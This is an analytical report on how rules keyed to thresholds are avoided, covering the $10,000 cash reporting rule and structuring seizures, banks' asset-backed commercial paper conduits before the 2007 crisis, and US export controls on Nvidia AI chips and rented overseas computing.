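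Richard Weber, who led the IRS's criminal investigators, similarly wrote in a reply quoted in Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* that the law did not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism of how investigators established intent. A shop that deposits $9,000 because that is what it took in can look the same on a bank statement as one that holds back cash to avoid a report. If investigators treat a pattern of deposits below $10,000 as sufficient proof of intent, they turn the intent test into another test of amounts, with a lower, unannounced threshold.

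The IRS announced in October 2014 that it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring unless there were exceptional circumstances, and the Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already fallen from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and they fell to 22 in 2015. In 2016 the IRS began writing to about 1,860 owners who might be able to claim their money back.

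Congress wrote much of the new policy into law in the Taxpayer First Act of 2019. The IRS may now seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner split it to conceal some other crime, and owners can ask for a prompt court hearing. Splitting lawful money to evade a report is still a crime. The law protects shopkeepers but makes investigators' work harder, because before seizing money they must now find signs of the underlying crime that the reports are supposed to help them find.

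### How much investigators use the reports

From 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the reports filed in those years. For 2023 alone, GAO could also count most use on agencies' own systems. Use that year on the portal and those systems combined covered less than 3% of the reports filed over the ten years. These figures measure use only roughly, because an investigator can read a report's main details in search results without opening it, and a bulk download counts as opening thousands of reports even if nobody reads them.

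An estimated 91% of the agencies called currency transaction reports important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90% also said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. IRS's *BSA Impact on Combating Crime* (2026) provides similar evidence. Of the criminal investigations that the IRS started from a filing in fiscal years 2023 to 2025, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a currency transaction report.

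Many officials told GAO that much of the reporting rule's benefit is indirect, because criminals change their behaviour to avoid the threshold and so become more likely to attract a bank's attention. On this view, the rule helps expose deposit splitting even when nobody reads a particular report. Banks recorded more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023.

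This is a good argument for having a threshold, but not necessarily for keeping it at $10,000. At $20,000, banks would have filed 65% fewer reports in 2023 and could still have watched for people splitting larger sums. Homeland Security investigators worry that an increase would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about the threshold. An estimated 76% of agencies expected an increase to hurt their ability to fight crime.

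The saving to banks is uncertain. FinCEN's figures imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, or roughly $70 million for the 20.9 million reports of fiscal year 2023. Several banks and credit unions put the cost at $10 to $81 per report. They have the same reason to overstate it as the banks in Alvero and colleagues' study, but they say FinCEN left out the time managers spend checking each form.

### A threshold that falls every year

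The $10,000 threshold set in 1972 was equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. Because the threshold has not risen with inflation, transactions of lower real value now fall into the more closely watched tier, as happened with the FDIC's old audit threshold. Annual filings rose by 62% between fiscal years 2002 and 2023. Inflation probably contributed, as did software that adds transactions together better than tellers do. Adjusting the threshold for inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014.

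Inflation has also widened the criminal offence. Someone who splits a $12,000 deposit to avoid a report can go to prison, though that sum is worth about $1,650 in 1972 money, too little to require a report under the original rule.

Two bills in Congress would raise the threshold to $30,000, still less than half the inflation-adjusted figure. The House bill, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act*, dates from March 2025 and was in committee in January 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. The committee has since reported it to the full House with an amendment. Senate Republicans introduced the *STREAMLINE Act* in October 2025. It would also adjust the threshold every five years for changes in consumer prices, according to American Banker's *Senate Republicans propose raising SAR threshold to $30K*.

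The Treasury set the threshold by regulation and could change it the same way. America's Credit Unions' *Follow-Up to Currency Transaction Report (CTR) and Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Roundtable* (2025) describes an August 2025 meeting at which the Treasury discussed the reports with banks and police. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was considering higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank had known its customer. A long relationship is an imperfect proxy for low risk, but a new customer cannot acquire one quickly.

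The Treasury has instead been lowering the threshold near the Mexican border. For about five months in 2025, money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas had to report cash transactions above $200 (FinCEN, 2025). *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order that sets the threshold at $1,000 for certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico. GAO's data give some support for focusing on money services businesses. In fiscal year 2023, agencies other than the FBI opened 9.8% of the reports these businesses had filed over the previous five years, compared with 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions.

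## Bank assets moved into off-balance-sheet vehicles before 2007

In the years before the 2007 financial crisis, large banks placed more than a trillion dollars of loans and securities in separate legal entities, where lighter rules applied. The banks kept most of the risk, because they promised to cover most of the losses themselves.

Assets that banks moved into off-balance-sheet vehicles escaped capital requirements. A bank funds most of its lending with borrowed money, including deposits, and the rest with capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money. Shareholders lose first when loans go bad, so a bank with more capital can absorb larger losses before it fails to repay its depositors. Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, required banks to hold capital of at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. An ordinary business loan counted in full, and safer assets counted for less.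 The requirement grew with each loan, so it did not jump when a bank reached a particular size, as requirements do at the $10 billion and $50 billion thresholds. It dropped abruptly when an asset stopped counting as the bank's own.

### How a conduit worked

The vehicles were called conduits. A bank, known as the sponsor, set up and managed the conduit, but the conduit owned the assets. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) describes these assets as mostly mortgages, customer receivables and other debts with three to five years to run. The conduit paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a short-term debt backed by the assets and usually due within 30 days. The main buyers were money market funds, which the law restricts to highly rated securities. When one batch of paper came due, the conduit sold another to repay it.

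A conduit could repay its maturing commercial paper only while investors kept buying new paper, so almost every sponsor gave the buyers a guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the sponsor repaid the paper whatever happened to the assets. Under a liquidity guarantee, it repaid the paper unless the assets were already in default. Some sponsors offered weaker protection through extendible notes, which let the conduit delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days, and the assets might default in the meantime. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) also issued longer-term debt that nobody guaranteed.

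### The capital behind $1 billion of loans

Regulators treated a credit guarantee as if the loans were still on the bank's balance sheet. They assumed that a liquidity guarantee covered a temporary shortage of cash and not bad loans, so they counted little or none of it. The calculation was

capital = amount guaranteed × share counted × risk weight × 8%

For $1 billion of ordinary business loans, with a risk weight of 100%, the results were as follows.

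| Treatment | Share counted | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| On the balance sheet | 100% | $80 million |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $80 million |
| US, liquidity guarantee of up to one year, before 30 September 2004 | 0% | $0 |
| US, the same guarantee from that date | 10% | $8 million |
| US, liquidity guarantee of more than one year | 50% | $40 million |
| Most of Europe, liquidity guarantee under Basel I | 0% | $0 |
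| Europe, liquidity guarantee under the standard version of Basel II | 20% | $16 million |

The commonly cited figure of one tenth therefore applies only to US banks from late 2004 onward. Only some European banks had moved to the newer Basel II rules by the summer of 2007.

The capital saving was often smaller than the table suggests. Sponsors usually added a credit guarantee covering 5% to 10% of a conduit's assets. For $1 billion of assets with a 10% credit guarantee, a US bank needed $15.2 million of capital, made up of $8 million for the credit guarantee and $7.2 million for the liquidity guarantee on the rest. AAA-rated securities also had a US risk weight of 20%, so $1 billion of them needed $16 million of capital on the balance sheet and $1.6 million in a conduit with a liquidity guarantee.

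### When default came too late to matter

Banks defined default so that the commercial paper almost always came due before the assets counted as defaulted. Investors therefore almost never bore the losses that would have justified a lower charge for liquidity guarantees. Suppose borrowers stop paying on 1 March and the contract treats a loan as defaulted after 90 days. The paper's buyers are typically due their money within a month. They refuse to buy more, so the bank has to repay them in full and take over the bad loans well before the end of May. Banks had moved the assets off their balance sheets and also given what was nearly a credit guarantee the legal form of a liquidity guarantee.

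When four US banking agencies explained their new capital charge in the Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), they acknowledged that a conduit might draw on its guarantee at the first sign of trouble in the assets, exposing the bank to credit risk. They had proposed counting 20% of short-term guarantees. In seven of the 13 letters they received, commenters objected that this was too high, mainly because past losses had been low, and the agencies settled on 10%. The industry had pushed for 7%, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules*. The agencies also loosened a proposed limit on funding overdue assets from 60 days to 90. Past losses were a poor guide because such a guarantee costs the bank almost nothing until a severe downturn, when it can cost a great deal.

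The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in off-balance-sheet vehicles. In 2003, American accounting standard-setters responded by requiring whoever held most of a vehicle's risks or rewards to put its assets on their own balance sheet. This would have returned the assets of many conduits, the vehicles that banks sponsored, to the banks' balance sheets. The banking agencies agreed to ignore those assets when calculating risk-weighted capital, on the ground that sponsors faced "limited risk exposure", but still counted them in the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets.

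Banks then got around the accounting test too. They could keep a conduit off the balance sheet by selling its expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs. If $1 billion of assets has a 1% chance of losing $100 million, the expected loss is $1 million. An outside investor who takes on that $1 million bears most of the risk under the accounting test, but if the default happens, the bank loses the other $99 million. According to Acharya and colleagues, one estimate put the notes that banks sold for this purpose at 0.1% of conduit assets. Citibank restructured two large conduits with $93 billion of commercial paper and kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

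### The run of August 2007

Acharya and colleagues assembled credit-rating reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009 and records of nearly 778,000 sales of the conduits' commercial paper in 2007 and early 2008. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks sponsored 74% of it and investment banks less than 1%. Citigroup, the largest sponsor, had $92.7 billion in conduits, slightly more than its regulatory capital. ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had conduits worth more than twice its capital.

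On 9 August 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, saying it could no longer value them. Within a day, the gap between the interest rate conduits paid on overnight paper and the Federal Reserve's target rate rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. The US market for conduits' paper shrank from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

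After 9 August, buyers pulled back more from conduits with the two weaker kinds of protection. Those conduits' paper fell to roughly half the level it would have reached had it kept pace with paper under liquidity guarantees. But the researchers found no significant difference between paper under liquidity guarantees and paper under credit guarantees, although US regulators required up to ten times as much capital for credit guarantees. Investors evidently judged, correctly, that the two guarantees were about equally good.

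| Guarantee | Paper outstanding, July 2007 | Share in default by the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| SIV | $104 billion | 16.6% |

Of the conduits' commercial paper, 97.5% did not default. If conduit assets lost 5% of their value, sponsors lost $68 billion and outside investors lost $1.7 billion. If the assets lost 15%, sponsors lost $204 billion and outside investors lost $5.2 billion. Acharya and colleagues attribute all of the sponsors' losses to commercial banks in their introduction, but their breakdown puts the banks' share at $51.5 billion to $154.4 billion. These totals are rough because few sponsors published their loss rates, so the rates had to be assumed. The split between sponsors and investors is much more certain because it is based on which conduits repaid.

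The assets had moved to a more lightly regulated entity while the risk stayed with the banks, much as renting computing abroad changes where a chip is without changing who uses it. Share prices fit this account. Over the three days around 9 August, shares in a bank whose conduits equalled its equity returned about 1.1 percentage points less than those of a similar bank without conduits. The researchers found no such relationship from January to July. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had guaranteed $12.5 billion of paper with $1.3 billion of capital. It could not honour its guarantees and had to be rescued on 17 August.

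### Were conduits mainly a way to save capital?

Another explanation is that banks set up conduits mainly to meet demand for safe, short-term debt, and that the capital saving was a secondary benefit. Money market funds wanted more of this debt than governments supplied. In July 2007, more asset-backed commercial paper than Treasury bills was outstanding in the United States. Banks were well placed to meet the demand because they knew the assets and could credibly promise cash. Conduits also let banks' corporate customers borrow against their unpaid invoices.

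Demand explains why people bought the paper, but not why sponsors chose liquidity guarantees over credit guarantees. Credit guarantees protected buyers at least as well, but covered only 13% of the paper at the start of 2007, compared with 61% for liquidity guarantees. They were more common among sponsors that did not face bank capital rules. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. The US market also stopped growing in late 2001, when the accounting review began, and started growing rapidly again in late 2004, after regulators had confirmed the lighter treatment. The evidence from the two countries and from the US rule change would be weak separately, but both, like the choice of guarantees, suggest that capital rules influenced banks' use of conduits.

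Acharya and colleagues also compared 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006. Banks with less equity relative to total assets had more paper under liquidity guarantees. A bank whose equity ratio was one standard deviation higher had about 40% less of this paper than the average. The amount of paper had no clear relationship with the official risk-weighted ratio, as one would expect if banks were using conduits to keep that ratio looking healthy.

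Many European banks had to count conduit assets in their total assets, so having a conduit would itself lower the ratio of equity to assets, which might explain the relationship. But the relationship persisted when the researchers used the previous year's ratio. It did not appear for credit guarantees, which saved no capital, although there were far fewer of those to study.

Their estimate of conduit profits is less convincing. Two banks reported fees of about 0.1% a year on the amounts they had committed, or $1 million on a $1 billion conduit. If shareholders want 5% a year more than safe lenders do, the full requirement of $80 million in capital costs an extra $4 million a year, and the conduit loses $3 million. With $8 million of capital, it makes $600,000. The researchers conclude that full capital requirements would probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits at all. But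 their calculation assumes a risk weight of 100%, and many of the largest conduits held AAA-rated assets. At the US weight of 20% for AAA-rated securities, the full requirement would have cost $800,000, and the conduit would still have made $200,000. Banks might also have charged higher fees if they had all faced the same requirement.

The capital saving was modest for the biggest banks as well. To put all the assets back on their balance sheets, the 30 largest bank sponsors would have had to find $69 billion, about 6% of their capital. Acharya and colleagues called regulatory arbitrage "the main motive" for conduits in an earlier draft and "an important motive" in the published article. The later wording fits the evidence better. Investors' demand made a large market possible, while capital rules largely explain who sponsored the conduits and which guarantee they chose.

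### Repairs, and where lending has grown since

Regulators have since narrowed the gap in capital requirements. New US accounting rules brought many conduits back on to their sponsors' balance sheets in 2010, and the banking agencies ended the exclusion they had granted in 2004. In 2009 the Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, agreed to raise the share of short-term liquidity guarantees that counts toward capital requirements under its standard approach from 20% to 50%. A bank guaranteeing $1 billion of ordinary loans would then need $40 million of capital, still half of what it would need if the loans were on its balance sheet.

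Another reform requires the sponsors of most asset-backed securities in the United States to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, with a special option for conduits, as the law firm Chapman (2014) explains. This addresses sponsors who sell bad loans and keep none of the risk, but it does little about conduits of the kind that failed in 2007, because their sponsors had kept nearly all of it.

Lending outside banks has continued to grow. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, publishes the broadest figures. Its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) found that non-bank institutions held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets. Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, compared with 4.7% for banks.

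These totals are a poor measure of how much activity has left banks to escape their rules. They include pension funds, insurers and ordinary share funds, and most of the growth in share funds came from rising prices. Banks still held 81.3% of loans. The FSB's narrower measure, which covers non-banks whose lending may create bank-like risks, was $76.3 trillion, including $5.3 trillion in securitisation vehicles. That figure may also overstate the danger, since the FSB leaves out the effect of existing safeguards.

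Private credit, in which funds and other non-banks lend directly to companies on negotiated terms, is a closer parallel. Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks' Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026) reports that the FSB values the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, while an industry association values it at $3.5 trillion. According to a news report carried by fortemag, the FSB attributes the market's rapid growth since the crisis partly to tighter bank regulation.

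Many private credit funds lock up investors' money and borrow little, so they are less exposed than conduits to a sudden run. But banks are still exposed to these funds, and American Banker's *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system* reports, citing the FSB's 2026 study, that some struggle to add up their exposures. When the FSB asked its member authorities to find private credit in their official data, those that could answer identified only about $0.5 trillion, partly because their reporting systems had no standard definition of it.

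## US export controls on AI chips: redesigned chips and rented computing

The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to stop Chinese companies from training AI models with military uses. A chip's measured performance largely determines whether it needs an export licence. Since 2022 the American chipmaker Nvidia has repeatedly redesigned its products to stay below the licensing threshold, and Chinese companies have rented faster chips in countries where Nvidia is allowed to sell them.

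The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It usually announces how it will treat licence applications. It refuses nearly all of them under a presumption of denial, and decides each one separately under case-by-case review.

### A limit on speed and connections

In October 2022, BIS required a licence for chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing speed of at least 4,800, measured as trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was an interconnect, the link through which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, so a slow interconnect makes a chip less useful for training even if it calculates quickly.

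Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with an interconnect of exactly 600 GB/s. For the Chinese market, Nvidia introduced the A800, which kept the A100's processing speed but had an interconnect of 400 GB/s. It later made the H800 from the newer H100 by cutting the interconnect from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by reducing either processing speed or interconnect speed. It reduced interconnect speed, which mattered less to its customers.

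These chips were legal, but BIS came to believe that they could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Later events support that view. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024. The slower interconnect made training harder, and DeepSeek's engineers had to write special software to cope with it.

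### Total processing performance and density

In October 2023, BIS dropped the interconnect condition and began using two measures of the chip itself, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor in square millimetres

If a chip can calculate at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value calculated at any of them. The area excludes the memory stacks packaged beside the processor.

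The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its processor covers 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.04.

For data-centre chips going to China, the new boundaries were as follows.

| Tier | TPP | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
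| Notification | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 |
| No requirement | All other chips | All other chips |

The A100 is 4% above the TPP limit and 2% above the density limit, so BIS probably set both with that chip in mind.

These calculations must use the chip's "dense" speed, which counts every multiplication. Nvidia's chips can skip some multiplications by zero, and Nvidia often advertises the resulting "sparse" speed, which is twice as high. Some press reports have used the sparse figure, which would wrongly give the A100 a TPP of 9,984.

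Exporters can send chips in the notification zone to China only if they apply to BIS at least 25 days before shipping. A law-firm article on Mondaq calls this a "gray zone" for chips that stay below the density limit but still defeat the purpose of the rule. Because of the zone, Nvidia would have to cut the A100's speed by more than half to avoid the notification requirement. Without the zone, a cut of about 4% would have freed the chip from the rule.

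The density limit is meant to stop companies from avoiding the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If a company divided the A100's design into two chips, each would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, and a buyer could use twice as many. But each would also have half the area, 413 square millimetres, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would need a licence. Chips from a design split into three would need one too. Density falls only if a chip does less computing per square millimetre, and a buyer who makes up for that with more chips has to pay for more silicon and usually more electricity.

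Splitting the design into four would give each chip a TPP of 1,248, which is below 1,600, so its density would no longer matter. BIS partly covers this case with an aggregation rule that counts chips on the same circuit board as one, so four on a board would again have a TPP of 4,992. A buyer could mount them on separate boards, but connecting so many boards would make training slower and more expensive.

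Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming chips, never need a full licence, and they need a notification only if their TPP is 4,800 or more. BIS considers a chip's features as well as its advertising, so relabelling a data-centre chip would not be enough to move it into this group. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card fell in the notification tier. Nvidia soon released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about 11% fewer processing cores, which brought its TPP just under 4,800.

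TPP and density are also hard to check before a chip is made. CSET says that factories making chips for other companies cannot work out either measure from the design files, so they mostly rely on what the customer tells them. BIS therefore uses a cruder warning sign, requiring factories to look more closely at any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

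### The H20 and what its TPP leaves out

Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its processor covers 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.91. It was just below the notification zone, with a TPP 32 points under 2,400 and a density under 3.2. (Using the sparse speed would give it a TPP of 4,736 and a density of 5.82, and would wrongly put it inside the zone.)

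| Chip | Interconnect | TPP | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 GB/s | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 400 GB/s | 4,992 | 6.04 | None | Licence |
| H100 | 900 GB/s | about 15,800 | about 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 400 GB/s | about 15,800 | about 19.4 | None | Licence |
| H20 | 900 GB/s | 2,368 | 2.91 | None | None |

Nvidia gave the H20 a processor the same size as the H100's but disabled most of its computing capacity. The disabled circuits still count towards the area, so performance density fell along with TPP. CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. By that measure, the H20 looks less than half as advanced as the older A100, even though it uses the same manufacturing process as the H100.

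The H20 also kept fast memory, which it can read at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with about 3,350 GB/s for the H100. A chip running a trained model has to read much of that model from memory for each piece of text it produces, so memory speed often limits it more than TPP does. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them.

BIS had chosen its measures mainly with training in mind. From late 2024, developers released models that reason at length before they answer, which takes much more computing after training. This made the H20 more useful, although neither the chip nor the rule had changed. Changes in how AI models used computing therefore weakened the rule, as did the redesign of chips.

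### Licence decisions on the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on chips it could no longer sell. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

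In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the sales. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same TPP, which is almost seven times that of the H20. Eight months earlier, the H20 had been too powerful to sell to China without a licence.

The rule that followed, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 GB/s. The memory limit fills part of the gap that the H20 exposed. Like the 2023 limits, the new limits follow existing products. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of about 6,000 GB/s.

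A chipmaker would gain little by designing a new chip just under the 21,000 threshold, because the lighter review covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Exporters must also explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. These conditions guard against redesign more directly than moving the threshold would have.

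The rule also caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s for American use, it could ship at most 200,000 to China and Macau. Limits on TPP and density apply to each chip, so they don't restrict the total computing power a country can buy.

It is less clear how much China wants the chips. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, May 2026) described Beijing's response to the H200 as lukewarm because the government was pushing companies to use Chinese chips. In August, The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* still described the H200 as cleared for export to China, while Trump had ruled out sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

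### Renting the chips in other countries

A Chinese company can rent Blackwell chips from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia or Indonesia and send its work there over the internet.

In 2023, BIS began to require licences based on where a customer or its parent company has its headquarters, because Chinese companies might otherwise have bought the chips through subsidiaries abroad. CSET says this was the first time BIS had used headquarters in this way. For example, BIS would probably approve a licence to send H100s to the Saudi subsidiary of a French cloud company, but would probably reject one for the Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. BIS also extended the chip controls from China and Macau to another 43 countries, partly because buyers there might pass chips on to China.

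Renting remained legal because the rules covered the chip's buyer but not the buyer's customers. BIS knew about this gap, because a commenter had warned that Chinese companies could send their computing work to other countries. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it shared the concern and was considering what to do.

Some of the deals since then have been large. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

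Companies have arranged these deals through intermediaries even though the deals were legal. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg report, says that Alibaba used a Singaporean shell company to access Nvidia chips in Malaysia owned by Megaspeed, another Singaporean company. A Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owned controlled the shell company. Such arrangements make it harder for BIS to learn how much computing Chinese companies rent and to apply any rule that depends on where the customer is headquartered.

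Smuggling restricted chips into China, by contrast, is evasion. In the summer of 2026, BIS enforcement staff began compiling two lists, one of countries with black markets that supply chips to China and one of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely. They started after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American systems. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining chips illegally and of using others remotely through a party in Thailand, though remote use was not against the rules at the time.

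### Country tiers that never took effect

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration had tried to control chips worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three tiers. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The bottom tier contained Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The middle tier contained all other countries, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal.

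Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 advanced chips, and could double it through an agreement with the US government. The quota limits how many chips a country can hold, and so how many it can rent out, without anyone having to identify the customers. But it also restricts countries that have no Chinese customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, called the framework "poorly calibrated", said officials had drawn it up without formally consulting the industry, and warned that it could weaken American leadership (SIA, 2025).

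The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, which reopened a gap that BIS had closed in 2023. The rule had moved the licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies to another part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could not be sure that the older requirement still applied.

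BIS did not settle the matter until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance saying that the licence requirement predated the diffusion rule and remained in force, though data centres already using such chips did not have to stop (BIS, 2026). The law firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity left by the rollback. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips exporters had sent to Chinese subsidiaries in the meantime. Exporters had some warning, because BIS said in its H200 rule of January 2026 that it was keeping its presumption of denial for these subsidiaries.

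### The November 2026 rule on remote access

By August 2026 the Commerce Department had shelved several draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand, but it later issued a new one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and formally repealed most of the diffusion rule. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will review applications case by case.

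The threshold for a significant amount is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An earlier note, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, repeats a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP is about 1,700 advanced chips, which would make the new threshold about 760 chips. The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used for V3 total about 32 million TPP, so renting a similar cluster would now require a licence. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so INF Tech's chips total roughly seven times the threshold and Tencent's about 45 times.

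BIS included an aggregation rule for data centres, as the Treasury did for cash deposits. It adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources and work as one, so an operator cannot split one large cluster across two buildings to stay below the threshold. But it seems that a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at every site. The sites could not easily train one large model together, but they could run finished models or train several smaller ones.

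Morrison Foerster was already advising operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese companies from the rest. Separating it may be a sensible way to comply, but it could also let an operator keep each site below 12 million.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This exemption is a substance test, because it depends on what the customer does with the chips. A customer could label language model training as recommender work, because the same chips can do both, and Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work.

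The rule brings back country tiers on a smaller scale. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties such as import restrictions or a lower status in the export-control system.

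### Can BIS regulate a rental?

BIS's legal powers cover the movement of goods, and renting a chip remotely does not move it. The Next Web reported in August that it was unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud computing at all. According to Tan, however, BIS could already attach conditions to a chip's export, including who may use it remotely, but had rarely if ever done so for cloud services.

For new exports, the November rule takes the approach Tan describes, and this is probably its strongest part legally. Its legal basis is less certain for chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts supplying a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies after receiving its chips, BIS treats the change of use as requiring a licence, even though the chips do not move. Data centres that were already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".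 Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legal status of such earlier deployments significant but contestable.

BIS also issued the rule without first asking for comments, relying on a 2018 export-control law that allows this (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Comments are open until January 2027, so BIS may still change the threshold or how it adds sites together.

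The Remote Access Security Act would remove most of these doubts about the bureau's authority by defining remote access to controlled chips as a form of export. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by August. The House also passed an earlier version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate.

The act would also cover data centres in the United States. The November rule apparently leaves these out because selling a chip to an American company for use in the country is not an export. Tan warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent American ones instead.

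### Is it better to close the gap?

The main argument for restricting rental is that, if the controls are meant to limit the models Chinese companies can train, it makes little sense to refuse them a chip and then let them use an identical one over the internet. BIS (2026) describes the November rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Supporters also argue that rental weakens America's bargaining position, because China has less reason to make concessions for chips that its companies can already use.

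But access to a rented chip is easier to end than access to a sold one. The company renting it out usually wants to keep buying American hardware, so the US government can press it to drop a customer by threatening to cut off its supplies. An H200 in a Chinese data centre is largely beyond American control. This makes it hard to defend licensing H200 sales to China while restricting remote use of the same chip in Malaysia. The best defence is that much of the rental market involves Blackwell chips, which are considerably faster, and that the H200 rule at least limits volume.

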